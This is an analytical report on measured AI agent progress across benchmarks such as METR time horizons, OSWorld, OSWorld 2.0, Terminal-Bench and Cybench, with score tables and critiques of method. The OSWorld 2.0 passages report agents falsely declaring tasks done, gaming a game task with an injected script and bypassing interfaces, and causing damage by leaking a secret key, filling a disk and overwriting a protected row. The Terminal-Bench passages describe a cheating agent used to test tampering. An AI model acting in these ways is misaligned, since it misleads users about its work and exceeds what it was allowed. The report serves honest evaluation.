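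METR has conceded much of this. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

The November update tested judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports. Neither task had a simple right answer that a program could check, and the results fit the view that a horizon of a working week applies mainly to work that a program can check.

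OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models.

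METR's formula gives a rough horizon from these figures. If the October tasks are at the logarithmic midpoint of each range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the two success rates give *h* ≈ 2.2 hours and *b* ≈ 0.66. Because *b* is low, success changes slowly with task length, and the length at which it reaches 80% is only about 16 minutes. A fit to two points is crude, but Naam reports the same 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and nine minutes for Google.

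Naam compares these with 80% horizons that forecasters have projected from benchmark scores, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous charts are "wrong" about real work but allows that they may be correct about the benchmark. The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, its staff choose what to delegate, and a task that takes an informed employee two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. Part of the 33-fold difference therefore comes from timing different people. But agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them in October, when the best models' horizon on METR's suite was about a working week.

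## Measured gains in operating desktops and websites

Between April 2024 and July 2026, the best recorded score on OSWorld rose from 12.24% to 90.2%, though the tasks, step limit and kind of agent all changed. In June 2026 the benchmark's developers released a much harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. The best agent at launch finished about a fifth of its tasks. By the end of the year, the best agents finished between a third and nearly half, depending on who ran the test and how.

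### What "from 12% to 66%" compares

GPT-4 scored the 12.24% using only a text description of the elements on the screen. The best agent that used only screenshots scored 5.80%, below the 8.1% that an agent would get by declaring every task impossible. Xie and colleagues found that agents struggled to turn a screenshot into exact coordinates for a click, repeated the same actions, and could not handle unexpected windows. The best score on tasks involving several applications was 6.57%.

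The leading agents now work from screenshots. In Yutori's copy of the maintainers' results, the best system that also reads the text description scored only 47.3%. For agents that use only screenshots, the rise quoted from the AI Index should therefore start at about 6%, which makes it roughly elevenfold instead of fivefold.

Other changes work in the opposite direction, since the 2024 agents were limited to 15 steps and tested on the unrepaired tasks. The later result most comparable to the 5.80% is probably GBOX Agent's 64.2% in November 2025, which it achieved from screenshots, with 15 steps and no separate channel for running code. GBOX Agent was tested on the repaired tasks and may have done more in each step, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the 58-point gap.

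### The record on OSWorld-Verified

Some of the published scores come from the benchmark's maintainers, XLANG Lab, and others from the companies that built the agents. To get a verified score, a developer gives the lab the agent's code, and the lab runs it and reports the result. The developer must let the lab disclose that code but can keep the underlying model private. Institutions the lab trusts may submit their own records instead, so a "verified" score does not always mean that the lab ran the agent.

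| Date | System | Score | Source of the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Maintainers | Writes code, 150 steps |
| Oct 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Maintainers | Writes code, best of ten attempts |
| Oct 2025 | AGI-0 | 76.3% | Developer | No longer on the official leaderboard |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% | Maintainers | Writes code, best of ten attempts |
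| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Maintainers | Writes code |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Developer | |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | Maintainers | No code channel, average of two runs |
| May 2026 | Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | Maintainers | Writes code |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Developer | |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Maintainers | Writes code |
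| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Maintainers | No code channel |

The maintainers' scores come from Yutori's copy. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, marks GPT-5.4's score as self-reported. R&D World (2026) took the June figure from Anthropic's system card. It also lists developers' own scores of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

When agents passed the students' 72.36% depends on whether unverified results count. AGI, Inc. claimed 76.3% for AGI-0 in October 2025. The result appeared on the official leaderboard and then disappeared, though the company stood by its claim and offered the results for download. The maintainers' August 2026 table does not include it, so it is unverified.

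Agent S3's 72.6% in December is the earliest verified score above the students', but it relied on choosing from ten attempts at each task. HIPPO Agent, a harness from Lenovo, beat the students' score in February 2026 with a single attempt per task. Among models working without a harness or a code channel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowly missed the students' score in March with 72.1%, and Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) and Holo3 (80.4%) passed it in April. Holo3's score was the first verified one above roughly 78.6%, the level needed for a statistically clear lead over the students.

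Developers' own scores are close to the maintainers' where the two can be compared, even though developers have an interest in reporting high ones. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, and the maintainers' table lists 62.9% and 86.0%.

In its audit, Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks invalid, so an agent that did what the user asked might not score much higher than 90.2%.

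### WebArena

GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks on WebArena's imitation websites in 2023. The AI Index reports that the best agent completed 74.3% by early 2026, a gain of about 60 percentage points in under three years. Website redesigns did not affect the comparison.

The best agent still scored slightly below the lower of the two human baselines. OSWorld 2.0 now provides a more demanding test of web work, since 62 of its 108 tasks require a browser.

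### What improved

Published work only partly explains the gains, because the companies behind many of the highest scores disclose little about their training. The best evidence of what caused the gains comes from open models and from harnesses that combine a known model with other components.

Finding the right place to click was a large part of the problem. With 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 51.0% in a harness where Jedi-7B, a small specialized model, located the items o3 chose to click. With 15 steps, the harness raised the score from 9.1% to 42.4%. Neither setup could run code. The harness may have helped in other ways too, but o3 could evidently plan many tasks that it could not carry out with a mouse on its own.

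Recordings of people using computers also helped. XLANG Lab examined UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the most successful models in mid-2025 with public technical details, and attributed their success mainly to large collections of these recordings. OpenCUA-32B scored 34.8%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model of the same size, scored 3.9%. XLANG Lab helped build OpenCUA, so it is not a neutral judge, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

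In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a checker scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. ByteDance presents UI-TARS-2 as an advance made by applying this method to multi-step tasks. UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1% in October 2025, up from 27.1% for an earlier 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS model in July. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the 26-point gain cannot be attributed to it alone.

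Holo3's results suggest that better training can matter more than size. The "A3B" in its full name means that about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. In July 2025, the best scores of two other models with that label, Kimi-VL-A3B and OpenCUA-A3B, were 10.3% and 19.9%. Holo3 reached 80.4% nine months later.

General progress in AI models also contributed. XLANG Lab noted that Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, scored 43.9% in 2025, slightly more than the specialized agents of the time. The lab took this as a sign that better reasoning and broader training help with computer use even when not aimed at it.

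Writing code instead of clicking gave agents a large advantage in 2025 and a much smaller one in 2026. In the summer of 2025, CoACT-1, which can do both, led the best model working alone by 17 points. A year later, Intelligence-Indeed Agent led Claude Fable 5 by four points. The newer models depend much less on a separate code channel, but models without one can still open a terminal window with the mouse and type commands into it, so their scores don't measure clicking alone.

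### OSWorld 2.0

Each of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 is a complete piece of work. In one, an academic wants to claim back the cost of a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent has to:

- read the reimbursement policy to find the right account codes;
- collect receipts from an email inbox and check them against a bank account;
- find the academic's employee number in an earlier claim;
- prepare attachments, fill in the form and submit it.

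*OSWorld 2.0* describes one attempt that took 493 steps across five applications. The agent submitted a claim but got some details of the daily allowance wrong and left out a few images, so it earned 76% of the credit.

A small group of trained annotators learned the software from tutorials and documentation, then devised about 90% of the tasks. They also built 31 websites to stand in for services such as Gmail, Slack and online banking. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In six tasks, the instructions or documents are incomplete or wrong, and the agent has to notice and ask a simulated user.

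The median human time of about 1.6 hours per task in *OSWorld 2.0* is approximate, because the two annotators who timed each task recorded ranges, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". *OSWorld 2.0* takes the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 30 to 60, the midpoints would be 20 and 45 minutes, and the task would count as √(20 × 45), or 30 minutes. These estimates are precise enough to show that the tasks take far longer than OSWorld's two-minute median, but not to distinguish a 90-minute task from a two-hour one. *OSWorld 2.0* gives no human success rate.

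**Scoring.** A task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The agent can meet them in any order. Some checkpoints carry more weight than others:

$$\text{task score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the agent met checkpoint *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the checkpoint's weight. The two people who tested each task also checked that the weights were balanced. The partial score is the average of the task scores, while the complete-success rate counts only tasks with a score of exactly 1. AI judges decide checkpoints worth 11.53% of the total, such as whether an email suits its context. In a test on 20 tasks, the judge model's decisions on such checkpoints matched people's 98.5% of the time.

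In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a complete-success rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. If the tasks it completed received full marks, the rest averaged about 43%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks at about $25 per task.

Success rates fell as tasks got longer, but were low even on the shorter ones. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. None of the four models in this analysis reached 50% in any length group, so the results do not give a time horizon in METR's sense.

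Tasks that are quick for people were often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents (an average partial score below 0.3) and only 11.1% were easy. Judging by the percentages, this group has just nine tasks, so the exact shares mean little. One reason for the difficulty is that agents work from screenshots. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent aims at where the pop-up was when it took the screenshot.

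### Where the agents failed

The agents could generally click, type and write code. They more often failed by losing track of the task, such as by dropping a stated requirement, missing a message or guessing when they should have asked. In one purchase-order task, a manager set budget rules over chat and later changed them. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the row intact but missed a late approval for one purchase.

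Agents also did little to catch their own mistakes, with every model spending less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. The developers had GPT-5.5 label the attempts and people verify the labels. About four in five attempts by both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 involved stopping too early or declaring the work done when it was not.

The same labels suggest the scores may be somewhat too low. In about 40% of attempts by these two models, a mismatch between the visible result and what the environment or checker recorded plausibly played a part. In a visa task, Claude noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 but the programme cost $18,000, asked for a new certificate and submitted the application. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the marks Claude still lost to the checker.

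Other attempts earned credit without using the skill the task was meant to test. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and sent the key presses. Agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the attempts the developers checked for this. Some agents also caused damage that isn't counted in the main score. One published a code repository with a secret key still in it, and another used up the remaining disk space downloading audio files.

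### Results since the launch

Claude Opus 5 has the best published complete-success rate, 44.33%, with a partial score of 77.67%. These figures come from the leaderboard on *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. The page also lists Claude Opus 5 with the same settings at 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation for the difference of about 14 completed tasks. Steel, a tracker that records who ran each test, lists the lower pair as Snorkel AI's own run. Until the higher pair is explained, it is safer to say that Claude Opus 5 can finish between 31% and 44% of the tasks.

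According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the benchmark's official leaderboard did not change between June 25 and early September. Most later results therefore come from developers and partners, who have not all run the same test.

| System | Partial score | Complete success | Run by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
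| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not given | Anthropic | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Google | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | August release |

These figures come from Steel's November table, which has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 has the table's highest partial score, but its lead is hard to interpret because Anthropic changed the tasks and grading. The benchmark's developers say scores are comparable only within one release, and the tasks and grading changed between the June and August releases.

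GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, so it does not show that the model finishes most of these tasks or has a desktop time horizon above an hour and a half.

Simular Sai scores six points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on partial credit but finishes fewer tasks. Sai might suit someone who wants a draft to correct, but the complete-success rate is more useful for deciding whether to hand over a whole job. Epoch AI charts only the complete-success rate for this benchmark and keeps the partial scores in its data files.

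Despite these problems, agents have improved since June. Even Snorkel AI's lower result for Claude Opus 5 is 11 points above Claude Opus 4.8's score at launch. Claude Opus 5 earned about 54% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish in that run, compared with 43% for its predecessor.

### Why the two series do not join

Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The second score is lower because the newer tasks take a person about 48 times as long, and one missed checkpoint out of 27 is enough to fail.

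A chart can't join the two series because results from models tested on both show that there is no reliable way to convert one score into the other.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, complete | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
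| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The last four models score within about three points of one another on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score of the four, at 72.1%, but on OSWorld 2.0 it earns 41.5% partial credit, nearly twice as much as any of the others. A model's score on the old test doesn't reliably predict its score on the new one, since Kimi K2.6 scored one point higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the old test and 19 points lower on the new one.

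The older benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, can also fail to show progress among the highest-scoring models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains in computer use over Claude Opus 4.8. Yet both models score 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, with Claude Opus 4.8's score coming from Anthropic's own test and Claude Opus 5's from the maintainers' table. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's partial scores are 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5.

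## Measured gains on terminal tasks

Agents have also improved quickly at using typed commands, but the gain can't be measured on a single series of scores because Terminal-Bench has gone through six versions since May 2025. The best agents now solve about nine in ten of the tasks its developers released in late 2025, and about two thirds of the harder set that followed. There is no human result to compare with either figure.

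### What a task contains

The Raman task from the first version is a fair example. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench page reproduces the short instruction, in which a user who has measured a graphene sample asks the agent to fit two peaks, G and 2D, to the data. The agent has to save each peak's position, width, amplitude and offset in "results.json", using a layout the user specifies. The agent using Terminus made a mistake with the units, which the user never mentions.

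Besides the instruction, the task has a container, tests and a reference solution that a person has checked. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that the tests inspect only the final state of the container. An agent can therefore produce five bad fits, notice, and pass with the sixth, but it fails if it prints a perfect fit without saving the file.

Every task also has a time limit, which can greatly affect scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI's models from Codex to Terminus 2, the newer version of the plain Terminus harness, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger time budget per task closed the gap, so the models could evidently do the work in the plainer harness but needed more time.

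### How the developers chose the 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench began with 80 tasks. For version 2.0, the developers wanted harder tasks and better checking. Snorkel AI, which contributed to that version, says the aim was to keep the best models below 50% while ensuring that a good enough agent could reach nearly 100%. The developers dropped some easy tasks, including a "Hello World" exercise, and some with arbitrary pass marks. They also dropped one that asked the agent to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw explain that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

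Of the 89 tasks, 26 are software engineering and nine are system administration. Scientific computing, security and data science have eight each, and the rest range from model training to video processing. The developers label four tasks easy, 55 medium and 30 hard.

With the 50% target, the benchmark's developers sought tasks that the best models would often fail, so early scores on 2.0 were low by design and do not estimate how much ordinary terminal work agents could do. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents its own benchmark, objects that such tasks often differ from what working developers do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work. Equally, an agent that fails half of these tasks may handle everyday commands well.

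### Why attempts fail

One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to build the Linux kernel from source code. An agent using GPT-4.1 opened the text editor nano, could not manage its interactive screen, and gave up instead of starting again with a different tool. At the time, Terminal-Bench listed chaining actions and reasoning over long contexts among the agents' main weaknesses.

Other failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues found that, in failed attempts at tasks that later needed repair, 28.8% of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write) went into work that the repaired versions show to be solvable.

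By August 2026 the leading models rarely ran out of time, because the developers had raised the time limits. According to Terminal-Bench, the errors that still cut attempts short were mostly model refusals and responses that exceeded the maximum length. Other attempts ran to the end but produced a wrong result.

### People have no score

The leaderboards list only agents, and Stanford HAI gives no figure for human performance either. Each task does come with a solution, a difficulty label, and experts' estimates of working time.

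In version 2.0, some of the reference solutions meant to prove that tasks could be solved did not reliably finish within the time, memory or processing power allowed. Estimates of working time can rank tasks by difficulty, but they do not show how many experts would succeed.

An agent that scores 87% on these tasks may well outperform a typical engineer. Few engineers know all 16 of the benchmark's categories well. Agents also work quickly. In tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, the four leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 averaged about 4.5 to 8.5 minutes per task. An engineer given time limits meant for agents would probably run out of time on many tasks. But if a different specialist took each task and had a day to spend on it, their combined score might be close to 100%.

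Either group could serve as a human baseline, and the choice between them could determine whether agents or humans score higher. Until somebody tests people on Terminal-Bench and reports who they were, any claim of human-level performance on it is unsupported. Such a test would be expensive, because version 4.0 allows eight hours for each of its 66 tasks and one person could spend up to 528 hours on it.

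### Where the 20% comes from

The AI Index's series starts at 20%, dated February 2025, but nobody could have measured that figure then, because Terminal-Bench's *News* dates the first version of the benchmark to May 19, 2025.

February 2025 is most likely a model's release date, which leaderboards sometimes use to date results. For example, Snorkel AI's copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard dates a 73.9% result for Gemini 3 Pro to November 18, 2025, almost six months before version 2.1 existed. The Terminal-Bench developers' table dates the same score to May 1, 2026. If Stanford HAI also used a release date, somebody ran a February 2025 model on the 2.0 tasks in November 2025 or later.

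It is less likely that the 20% came from the first version of the benchmark. Stanford HAI cites only the 2.0 leaderboard, and scores on the first version were soon much higher. *Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 Model Card* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the best score in May 2025 as 43.2%, by Claude 4 Opus. The company Warp had reached 52% by late June.

The 77.3% at the other end of the series matches the 2.0 leaderboard entry for GPT-5.3-Codex in a harness called Droid, though the AI Index does not name the system.

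If the dates are the models' release dates, the rise from 20% to 77.3% is a better comparison than it first appears, because both models worked on the same edition of the tasks, though the harnesses may have differed. The 20% score also doesn't show what users could get from an agent in February 2025, since the older model would have been tested later, possibly with a harness that did not exist then.

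### The repair of May 2026

The 28 faulty tasks in version 2.0 had three kinds of fault. Nine relied on something from the internet that had changed since the developers built them. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In the others, the instructions did not match the tests. Terminal-Bench credits the Chinese AI company Z.AI with contributing to 11 of the fixes. In the repaired version, at least one agent has solved every task.

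Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 page lists scores before and after the repair for 14 pairs of model and harness. The average gain was 4.8 points, but gains varied widely between pairs.

| Model | Harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 57.8% | 66.1% | +8.3 |
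| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 61.3% | 67.1% | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 63.0% | 70.7% | +7.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6's overall score rose by 12.1 points. If its results on the 61 unchanged tasks stayed the same, its success rate on the repaired ones rose by about 38 points. The repair also reversed the ranking of the two harnesses. The model scored almost 5 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code before the repair, and more than 6 points lower afterwards.

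Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their broad order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faulty version was therefore good enough for telling strong agents from weak ones, but it could have badly misled readers about how much of the benchmark an agent could do, or which of two harnesses suited a model better.

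### Gaps that mean nothing

On the official version 2.1 leaderboard of July 2026, the two best systems scored 83.8% ± 1.2 and 83.1% ± 1.1. Snorkel AI's copy lists them as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, with almost the same scores but margins of 2.3 and 2.2. Its margins are about twice the official ones throughout the table. The official margins appear to be standard errors, while Snorkel AI's appear to be 95% margins of error, which are 1.96 times as large.

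The margin of a difference combines both systems' margins:

$$1.96\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 3.2$$

Claude Fable 5 could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 points behind GPT-5.5 to 3.9 points ahead, so its measured lead of 0.7 points doesn't show which system is better. The Claude run cost about $550 and the GPT-5.5 run about $2,060.

The top scores on the archived leaderboard for version 2.0 are just as close. A harness called NexAU-AHE, running GPT-5.5, leads with 84.7% ± 2.1, and by the same calculation chance could explain its lead over each of the next four entries. For these five entries, the evidence doesn't support Snorkel AI's claim that "the rank order is real", though Snorkel AI also points out that the intervals overlap heavily.

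These margins cover only the variation when an agent repeats the same tasks, and leave out the choice of tasks. If *pᵢ* is an agent's chance of success on task *i*, and the agent makes *k* attempts at each of *T* tasks, the full standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{T} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{Tk}}$$

The first term reflects the choice of tasks, and the second reflects the randomness of repeated attempts. The published standard error of 1.2 points must be the second term alone, because even 445 independent attempts (89 tasks, five times each) would give 1.7 points at this success rate. The published value implies a full 95% margin of about 6 points for Claude Fable 5, instead of 2.3.

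The narrow margin is suitable for judging which of two agents did better on these 89 tasks, but estimating how much terminal work of this kind an agent can do requires the wide one.

Differences between testers add more uncertainty, and no published margin includes it. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in OpenAI's testing but about 81% in Anthropic's, which used the mini-SWE-agent harness. The official leaderboard lists it at 78.0% in Terminus 2, 10 points below OpenAI's figure. Scores can differ even for the same model and harness. Snorkel AI's page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 at 70.7% in the version comparison and 65.6% in the leaderboard.

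By autumn, Terminal-Bench 2.1 was close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong systems. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 87.4% ± 1.8 on the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% in tests by Artificial Analysis and 85.0% in tests by Vals AI, which has since archived the benchmark.

### A harder benchmark under the same name

Version 3.0, released in July 2026, shares little with its predecessor except the format. It has 74 tasks in seven domains, and many are not programming tasks. Depending on the task, the agent must submit a design file for a mechanical part, a musical score, a formal proof or a set of business decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the best score at release, 34.4%.

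More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks. Terminal-Bench describes a review in which experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that their instructions matched the tests. The developers also ran three kinds of agent on the candidate tasks. An "oracle" agent applied the reference solution, which should pass. A cheating agent tried to pass without doing the work, which should fail. Leading ordinary agents showed how the tasks behaved in normal use.

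The tests now run in a separate container. When the agent stops, the software copies the agent's finished files, logs them and loads them into the test container. The agent cannot tamper with the tests because they were never on its machine, and the developers can grade the saved files again if they later correct a test.

The developers made a riskier choice in letting agents use the internet freely. They simply instruct agents not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task, and call this "surprisingly effective", but it depends heavily on agents following the instruction. Six weeks after the release, the developers removed two tasks because solutions to them had become public.

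Six systems have scores on three versions. The 4.0 scores come from Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 page.

| System | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor CLI | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% (in Grok Build) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
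| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Version 3.0, the harder set, separates the models better than version 2.1. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0, where it solved 60% more tasks. Claude Fable 5 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 40% less to run.

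By late November, the best score on version 3.0 was Claude Opus 5's 42.7%. Few newer models have a score on it because the developers had replaced it by the end of August.

### Versions 4.0 and 4.1

The developers now give the benchmark software-style version numbers. Agents have to rerun the tasks when the first digit changes, but if only the second changes, saved results can be regraded with the new tests. Version 4.0 therefore requires new runs, although it is a maintenance release of 3.0 and adds no tasks. The developers removed eight tasks, of which two were too easy, two provoked refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

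Scores still changed after maintenance, with Claude Fable 5 rising from 33.8% to 44.5%. It had solved the equivalent of 25 of the original 74 tasks, so removing eight tasks would have raised its score to only about 38%, even if it had failed all eight. The remaining gain of at least 6 points must come from the repaired tasks, longer time limits, different settings or chance.

The top entries on the 4.0 leaderboard show why scores should be reported with costs. All the runs below used the models' highest effort setting, and each cost covers the whole benchmark.

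| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is larger than chance would explain, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 could be due to chance. The last three systems scored about the same, though one cost about ten times as much as another.

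Later results are a little higher. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Snorkel AI lists the same Kimi model at 60.9%, so first place depends on who ran the test. On version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but revised tests, a system called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65.8% on version 4.1, one point more than on version 4.0.

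The best evidence of progress comes from comparisons within version 4.0, where successive models attempted the same tasks in the same harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May 2026, scored 23.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.9% in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% in September. This gain of 41 points in four months is too large to be explained by the margin of error. OpenAI's cheaper models also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, scored 37.3% at a cost of $2,500, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from September, scored 58.2% for $600.

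Some of this gain could come from exposure to the tasks, which have been public since July. The developers put a marker in the files to ask AI companies to keep them out of training data, but it can't prevent companies from training on them. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the 30 of the 41 points that Claude Opus 5 had already gained, because that model came out only 11 days after the tasks did.

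## Measured gains on cybersecurity challenges

Terminal-Bench has no human results, but Cybench includes a human solve time for every challenge. In 2024 the best agent solved about one in six Cybench challenges. By early 2026 the best agents solved nearly all of them, so Cybench can no longer show how fast agents are improving. Better comparisons with people come from live competitions and from a study in which agents and professionals tested the same network.

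### Cybench and its 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues collected 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The challenges fall into six categories: cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and miscellaneous. They are at a professional level, whereas earlier collections drew on contests for school and university students.

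In unguided runs, agents received a challenge's description and files and had 15 actions to find the flag. In guided runs, they first answered a series of smaller questions that led towards the flag, with five actions for each. The AI Index and most later reports quote unguided scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score in 2024, solving seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%). GPT-4o came second with 12.5%. With guidance, GPT-4o captured two more flags, but Claude captured one fewer.

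Without guidance, no agent solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the challenges at or below that level. The hardest challenge had a first solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes, 136 times as long. The limit of 15 actions probably made the cut-off sharper, since a long challenge may need more even when the agent knows what to do. With guidance, GPT-4o solved a challenge with a first solve time of 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one of 2 hours and 3 minutes, though Claude also had a fuller terminal and three attempts.

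### What a first solve time measures

Because only the fastest team counts, a first solve time depends on how many teams took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams' times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The fastest of *N* teams will then typically need

$$t_{\text{first}} \approx m \times 2^{-z_N}$$

Here *m* is the median team's time, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* teams usually beats the median, about 2.5 for 100 teams and 3.2 for 1,000. A challenge that takes the median team three hours would have a first solve time of about 32 minutes among 100 teams and 20 minutes among 1,000. Judged by first solve time, the same challenge would look easier in a more popular competition.

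First solve times can rank challenges by difficulty, but they are a poor measure of working time. They can overstate it because teams usually have many challenges open at once and tend to begin with those that look easiest. If the clock starts when the competition opens, a challenge that every team leaves until the second day will have a first solve time of more than 24 hours, even if the first team to solve it needs only three hours of work. The 24 hours and 54 minutes for Cybench's hardest challenge may well include time that the team spent on other challenges or asleep.

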